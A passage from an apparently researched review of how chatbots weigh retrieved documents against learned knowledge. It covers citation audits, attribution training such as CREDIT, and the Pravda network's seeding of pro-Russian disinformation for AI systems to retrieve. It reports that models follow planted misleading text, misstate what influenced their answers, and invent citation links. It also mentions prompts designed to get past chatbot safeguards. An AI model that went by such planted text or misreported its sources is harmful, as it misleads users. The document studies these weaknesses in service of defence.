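The topic labels are better evidence for grouping, since a topic does not show who wrote a page or how reliable it is. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) also found in *Beyond URLs* that detailed labels work best. Quality scores on a fine scale sped up training about as much as addresses did, while the same scores rounded to three levels did not help. This may not mean that the model needs more than a distinction between good and bad pages, because the corpus already excluded pages with low scores, which left the three levels little to separate.

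Adding a web address to the prompt can also change a trained model's answers. On a common-sense test with no examples given, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. This doesn't necessarily show that the model treats the trivia site as more reliable, because a model that has learned what each site's pages are like will continue a 4chan page in the style of 4chan.

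To test this directly, researchers would pretrain a model on contradictory facts placed under two sites' addresses, one that usually agrees with the rest of the corpus and one that doesn't, and then ask about those facts with no address in the prompt. The MeCo experiments did not include such a test. The experiment with TechNews and BusinessNews comes closest, but it used fine-tuning on a tiny dataset.

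### When a document overrides what the model has learned

A retrieved document can also contradict what the model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that published estimates of which prevails differ greatly. When Longpre and others (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, models still gave their memorised answer 47% of the time. When Xie and others (2024) supplied fluent text written to support a different answer, models followed the text 96% of the time. Chen and others (2022) found that models with 50 to 100 passages in the prompt gave their memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

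The quality and quantity of the evidence explain much of this. Swapping one name in a passage may leave other details that no longer fit, whereas a passage written from scratch is coherent. The studies also used different models, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But newer models are still vulnerable to plausible text. The same paper cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it was supposed to answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction.

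At least some models are less likely to accept a claim stated without support. In the experiment with news sites, GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers after a site contradicted them, GPT-4o kept 87%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models made the best use of outside claims on subjects where their own answers were most accurate, so retrieval may help least where those answers are least accurate.

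A model's confidence in an answer is a poor guide to whether it will keep that answer when the prompt contains misleading material. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions that it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8% when they added misleading material to the prompt. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other AI agents in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

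Knowledge of related facts was a better guide. For each question, the researchers wrote roughly eight others about the same person or thing. They multiplied the model's success rate on the original question by the geometric mean of its success rates on the related ones. Among facts that the model had answered perfectly, they then compared those with the highest and lowest scores. After a milder form of social pressure, accuracy fell by 17.6 points for the top 35% of facts and by 28.8 for the bottom 35%. Three other models showed a similar gap. A retrieved document can therefore probably overturn a fact more easily if the model learned it in isolation, for example from an obscure article.

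Researchers looking for the parts of a model that settle these conflicts first identified attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that seemed to push the answer towards either the document or the stored fact. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later findings that a head's effect can reverse when the conflict changes only slightly, so adjusting one head does not reliably make a model follow its documents.

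*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were less likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or remain in dispute than about stable facts. A fact's stability was a better predictor of this than its popularity. Presumably the training data contains several competing answers, and one new document does not outweigh them. Retrieval may therefore be least effective for questions where a model's stored knowledge is most likely to be out of date.

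## Which websites chatbots cite when they search the web

In most of the retrieval experiments described so far, researchers chose the documents, but in a commercial chatbot the company's search system chooses them. Users see only the links in the answer. Researchers audit these links by asking several chatbots questions and counting the websites they cite.

### Each product's favourite sources

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 links from real conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the links went to news sites, and the most-cited outlets differed by company. Reuters received 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news links, and the Associated Press received 12.2%. Google's models cited Indiatimes most often (4.3% of their news links), while Perplexity's models cited the BBC most often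 (3.2%).

Low-quality outlets were rare. Between 15% and 26% of the news links went to outlets popular mainly with Democrats, and about 1% or less to outlets popular mainly with Republicans. These labels come from the party registration of the Twitter users who shared each outlet, so they describe the outlet's audience rather than the cited article.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of the links, and a third of those links went to government sites. Few of the 25 were news outlets. Of all the sites cited, 59% received only one link.

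Language models may have written many of the pages that chatbots cite, and a link to such a page does little to show where its facts came from. A detection program labelled about 16% of the cited pages it could check as AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, and lowest for ChatGPT, at 7.3%. The true share could be higher, because the program missed nearly a third of the articles in a test on sites known for AI-written text.

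Google's own products also draw on different sources. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used 55,393 trending searches to study AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Nearly 30% of the sites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes another audit of 11,500 searches, in which Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini shared, on average, less than 20% of their sources.

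Muck Rack's *AI gives millions of answers every day. Here's where they come from* (2026) analyzed 25 million links and, unlike these audits, covered Claude. The company, which sells public relations software, found that Claude cited sources less often than ChatGPT and relied heavily on scientific research. It also found that Gemini linked to Reddit far more often than the other two.

The number of links a product gives can also vary widely between audits. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT linked to an average of 2.0 pages per answer to questions about brands, and Gemini to 10.1. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, ChatGPT averaged 14.7 links and Gemini 7.3. Perplexity averaged 7.9 links in that audit but gave none in 96% of its answers about brands in the other. The audits differed in their questions and dates, and perhaps in how the researchers connected to each product.

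### How often chatbots cite Wikipedia

Two marketing companies that track brands in AI answers have published figures for Wikipedia that sound very different. Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?* reports that Wikipedia accounted for 0.39% of 7.6 billion links collected between May 2025 and August 2026. Peec AI's analysis of 30 million sources, published in March 2026, ranked Wikipedia fourth among all websites.

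Both figures can be right because one is a share and the other is a rank. Chatbots link to so many sites that a site can rank near the top with a small share of the links. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, Wikipedia ranked first with 3.6% of the links.

A third measure, the share of questions that led to at least one Wikipedia link, gives much larger numbers. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested 11,000 questions and found a share of 49% for GPT-4o mini with web search.

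Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions with ten links each, and 36 of the answers include one Wikipedia link. The other 964 links go to hundreds of sites, none of which receives more than 20. Wikipedia is then the most cited site and appears in 36% of answers, but it receives 3.6% of the links.

| Audit | Questions | Product | Measure | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Old Google searches | GPT-4o mini with search | Questions with a link to it | 49% |
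| Huang and colleagues | Old Google searches | Google AI Overviews | Questions with a link to it | 28% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Politics, health, environment | Four chatbots | Share of links | 3.6% |
| Limy | Questions tracked for companies | Five products | Share of links | 0.39% |
| Peec AI | Questions tracked for companies | Several products | Rank among websites | 4th |

The 28% for AI Overviews may understate how often Wikipedia appears in them, because Google produced an Overview for only 57.8% of the searches. If the 28% includes searches without one, Wikipedia appeared in nearly half of the Overviews that Google did produce, about the same as for GPT-4o mini.

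The choice of questions also affects how often chatbots cite Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues took their questions from Natural Questions, where the answers come from Wikipedia, and this probably raised Wikipedia's figures. Within that set, GPT-4o mini cited Wikipedia for 74% of questions about music but only 35% of those about business. Limy tracks questions that matter to 977 companies, and more than half of its links come from commercial questions, such as which product to buy. Wikipedia's share was barely higher for questions Limy classes as informational (0.42%) than for commercial ones (0.37%), but even the informational questions probably concern Limy's customers' industries.

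The share of links that go to Wikipedia also varies by product. In Limy's data, it was 0.96% for OpenAI and 0.14% for Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of Google Search. AI Mode supplied over 40% of all the links, so leaving it out would raise Wikipedia's overall share to nearly 0.6%.

The date of measurement may matter most. Wikipedia's share of OpenAI's links fell from 5.32% in May 2025 to 0.29% in August 2026, while its share in the other products showed no clear trend. OpenAI may have changed its search system, or Limy's customers may have changed the questions they track. Later months contain more links, so they count for more in the total. A simple average of the 16 monthly figures would be 0.72%, almost twice the published 0.39%.

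How researchers count citations can also change a ranking. Gemini sends some of its links through a redirect service, and *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) reports that counting the redirect addresses as publishers would change which sites appear to be cited most.

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025, so audits of earlier answers, such as Yang's, could not include it. The only encyclopedias that Huang and colleagues named among GPT-4o mini's leading sources in March 2026 were Wikipedia and Britannica. Grokipedia was therefore not a leading source in their data, though it may have been cited occasionally.

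A chatbot that cites Grokipedia may also be crediting it for the work of Wikipedia's editors. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that much of Grokipedia's text derives from Wikipedia, although Grokipedia cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable.

### Wrong links and unused links

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism of eight search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Gemini, Copilot and two versions of Grok. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

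The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer, and the paid versions gave confident wrong answers more often than the free ones. The tools invented some links, and other links led to syndicated or copied versions of the article. Licensing deals with publishers did not guarantee accurate citations.

Users rarely ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, so the test doesn't measure how often everyday citations are wrong. Other studies have found problems in ordinary answers. According to Yang, a 2025 study found that Copilot misattributed or wrongly summarised many news articles when answering questions about Taiwan's presidential election. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four search tools, in which the links fully supported only 51.5% of the statements in the tools' answers.

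Even when a chatbot links to a page correctly, that page may have contributed little to the answer. Huang and colleagues split answers into single statements and had a program estimate how well each cited page supported those statements. In Google's AI Overviews, Wikipedia pages scored 5.4 percentage points above the average for the pages cited in the same answer, while social media and forum pages scored 22.1 points below it.

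Some of Wikipedia's advantage may come from the method. The program scored each page by its best-matching part, so long pages, including many Wikipedia articles, had more chances to score well. The links also leave out some of what the system read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a study that separated the pages a chatbot appeared to visit from those it cited.

### When the model already knows the answer

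A page can support every word of an answer that the model would have given without it. To find out whether a document in the prompt made a difference, researchers usually remove it and measure the change in the answer's probability. The simplest score is

score = log P(answer, with every passage) − log P(answer, with one passage removed)

Suppose a model that has not learned Lake Baikal's depth gives "1,642 metres" a probability of 0.95 with an encyclopedia article in the prompt and 0.10 without it. The article's score is then about 2.25. If another model has already learned the depth and gives probabilities of 0.95 with the article and 0.94 without it, the same article scores only about 0.01.

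In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested how this affects four existing methods. They fine-tuned three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then built prompts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained three passages from the texts used in fine-tuning and three from texts held back. GPT-4o edited the passages into one continuous document, and the researchers kept track of where each passage came from.

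Fine-tuning changed which passages the methods ranked highest. The agreement between a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers also adapted the methods to decide whether each passage supplied new information or repeated something the model had already learned. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

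The second result is a little unfair to the methods, which were not designed for that task. The models may also have seen some of the held-back text in pretraining. The score of 0.01 in the Baikal example correctly measures influence, because removing the article would hardly change the answer, but it doesn't mean that the article is irrelevant or fails to support the answer.

### Training a model to name what it relied on

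In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models tell the user when information in the prompt changed an answer. To check whether it had, they gave a model a question along with information pointing to one answer, such as a user's suggestion, then asked the question four more times without the information.

If the model gave the suggested answer with the information but no more than once in four attempts without it, they counted the information as influential. If the model gave that answer at least three times without it, or did not give it when the information was present, they counted the information as not influential. They left out the remaining cases. The main score was

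balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential cases credited + share of other cases not credited)

A model that always or never credits the user's suggestion scores 0.50. GPT-5.5 credited the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it influenced the answer and 23% of the others, so it scored ½ × (0.55 + (1 − 0.23)) = 0.66, the best of 11 leading models. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion in 71% and 65% of these cases, respectively, so its statements were very little help in telling the two kinds of case apart. The other nine models credited an influential suggestion at most 31% of the time.

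The researchers' training method, CREDIT, starts with a model's own answers, each ending with a line that begins "RELIED ON". They rewrite that line to match the result of the removal test, leaving the reasoning and answer unchanged, then fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. They use four kinds of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI.

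| Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights | Balanced accuracy for user suggestions |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 |
| Told to name only information that changed its answer | 0.51 |
| Trained to admit the influence in its reasoning | 0.50 |
| Trained with the correct lines shuffled between examples | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 0.86 |

The shuffled version failed, so the gain did not come from learning the format. The model trained to mention influence in its reasoning did so fairly accurately, with a score of 0.74, but did not mention the influence in its final answer. CREDIT also did more than check whether the answer matched the suggestion, since it still scored 0.77 when the two matched.

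CREDIT's more relevant results for web search are those on tool outputs, where it raised the score from 0.72 to 0.84. With long passages written to support wrong answers to science questions, the score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, the score was only 0.75. Zhou and colleagues tested mainly short answers and trained models with 7 to 14 billion weights, so CREDIT's accuracy is unknown for real searches, which may return ten documents that partly agree and lead to answers of several paragraphs.

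The method also doesn't measure what a source contributed in pretraining. If a model learned Baikal's depth from Wikipedia during pretraining and would have answered correctly without searching, "RELIED ON: none" is correct.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, whose sites Tilde kept out of TildeOpen's training data, spreads pro-Russian claims in many languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024, and it published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to Bergmanis and colleagues. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network has about 150 sites, which republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of publishing original stories. Because the sites have few human readers, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suggested in February 2025 that their real audience was AI systems.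 Researchers call targeting AI systems in this way "LLM grooming".

The Decoder reported that in March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by a Russian disinformation network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza, in *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), and many other outlets cited this figure.

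In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of prompts or its rules for scoring answers. They also argued that it had chosen obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and that it had counted some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. They proposed "data voids" as an alternative explanation, meaning subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns mostly unreliable ones.

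Researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, four times each in Manchester and Bern, and got 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Four answers, or 1%, used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
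| Taken from NewsGuard | Did a Ukrainian defence official steal $46 million? | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 |

The pattern fits the data-void explanation, but the evidence is limited. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that the 34 answers linking to Pravda sites came from only five questions. Copilot gave 28 of those answers, and for three questions it linked to a Pravda site all eight times. Repeating a question shows how consistently a chatbot answers it, but adds little evidence about other questions.

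Data voids don't rule out manipulation either. If somebody invents a theft by a Ukrainian official, no reliable outlet will have covered it, so the false story creates a data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Even so, a network that republishes material indiscriminately will fill many gaps without targeting them.

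### Why the rates differ so much

Later tests have not settled on a single rate.

| Test | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some about well-known claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one Russian outlet under EU sanctions | about 17% |
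| GDI, October 2026 | Contested subjects with little mainstream coverage | 70–71% |

InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reported that the Demos result comes from 3,000 answers by five models. Demos, a British think tank, found that another 31% of the answers used the outlet's claims without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. The Global Disinformation Index's (GDI) *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) collected 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. GDI deliberately chose subjects with a data void and counted contested claims as well as false ones. Its high rate therefore supports the idea that thin coverage is the main weakness, but is little guide to how models answer ordinary questions on Ukraine.

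In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a larger study they published in December. It found that leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier, higher figures mainly to the small scale of those tests. But a small sample makes a rate less certain without pushing it upwards, so the choice of questions seems a better explanation.

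NewsGuard's regular audits cover false claims in the news generally, so they do not directly repeat its Pravda test. Chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time on average in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that chatbots had begun to search the web and to refuse fewer questions in the meantime. Part of the rise may come from fewer refusals, since a chatbot that refuses to answer cannot repeat a falsehood. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

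### Separating training from retrieval

These tests mostly concern chatbots that can search the web, although the word "grooming" suggests that the network changes a model's weights. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Sadeghi, who co-wrote the March 2025 audit, now defines grooming as publishing unreliable content on a large scale so that AI systems retrieve and use it.

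Some evidence suggests that chatbots pick up Pravda's stories through web search. In August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated a recent Pravda story about the speaker of Moldova's parliament. The Decoder reported that Copilot, which had stopped citing Pravda's websites in March, was now citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. A change in Copilot's search filters would explain this switch more easily than a change in what its model had learned.

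A direct test would be to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off. If the model repeats a claim only with search on, the retrieved pages are responsible. If it repeats the claim with search off, it may have learned it in training, or it may be agreeing with a leading question. Asking about equally plausible claims that nobody has published would help distinguish these two explanations. Publication dates would also help, since a model cannot have learned a story in training if the story first appeared after its training data ended. An auditor with access to the search system could also block Pravda's sites and their copies, then see whether the false answers stop.

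To measure the Pravda network's effect on training, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without its articles and test both with search off. Tilde did not train a second TildeOpen to make this comparison. The comparison would measure only the effect of Pravda's copies, because the same stories also appear in the Russian state media that the network copies. To measure the stories' influence through all sources, researchers would need a third model trained without them in any form.
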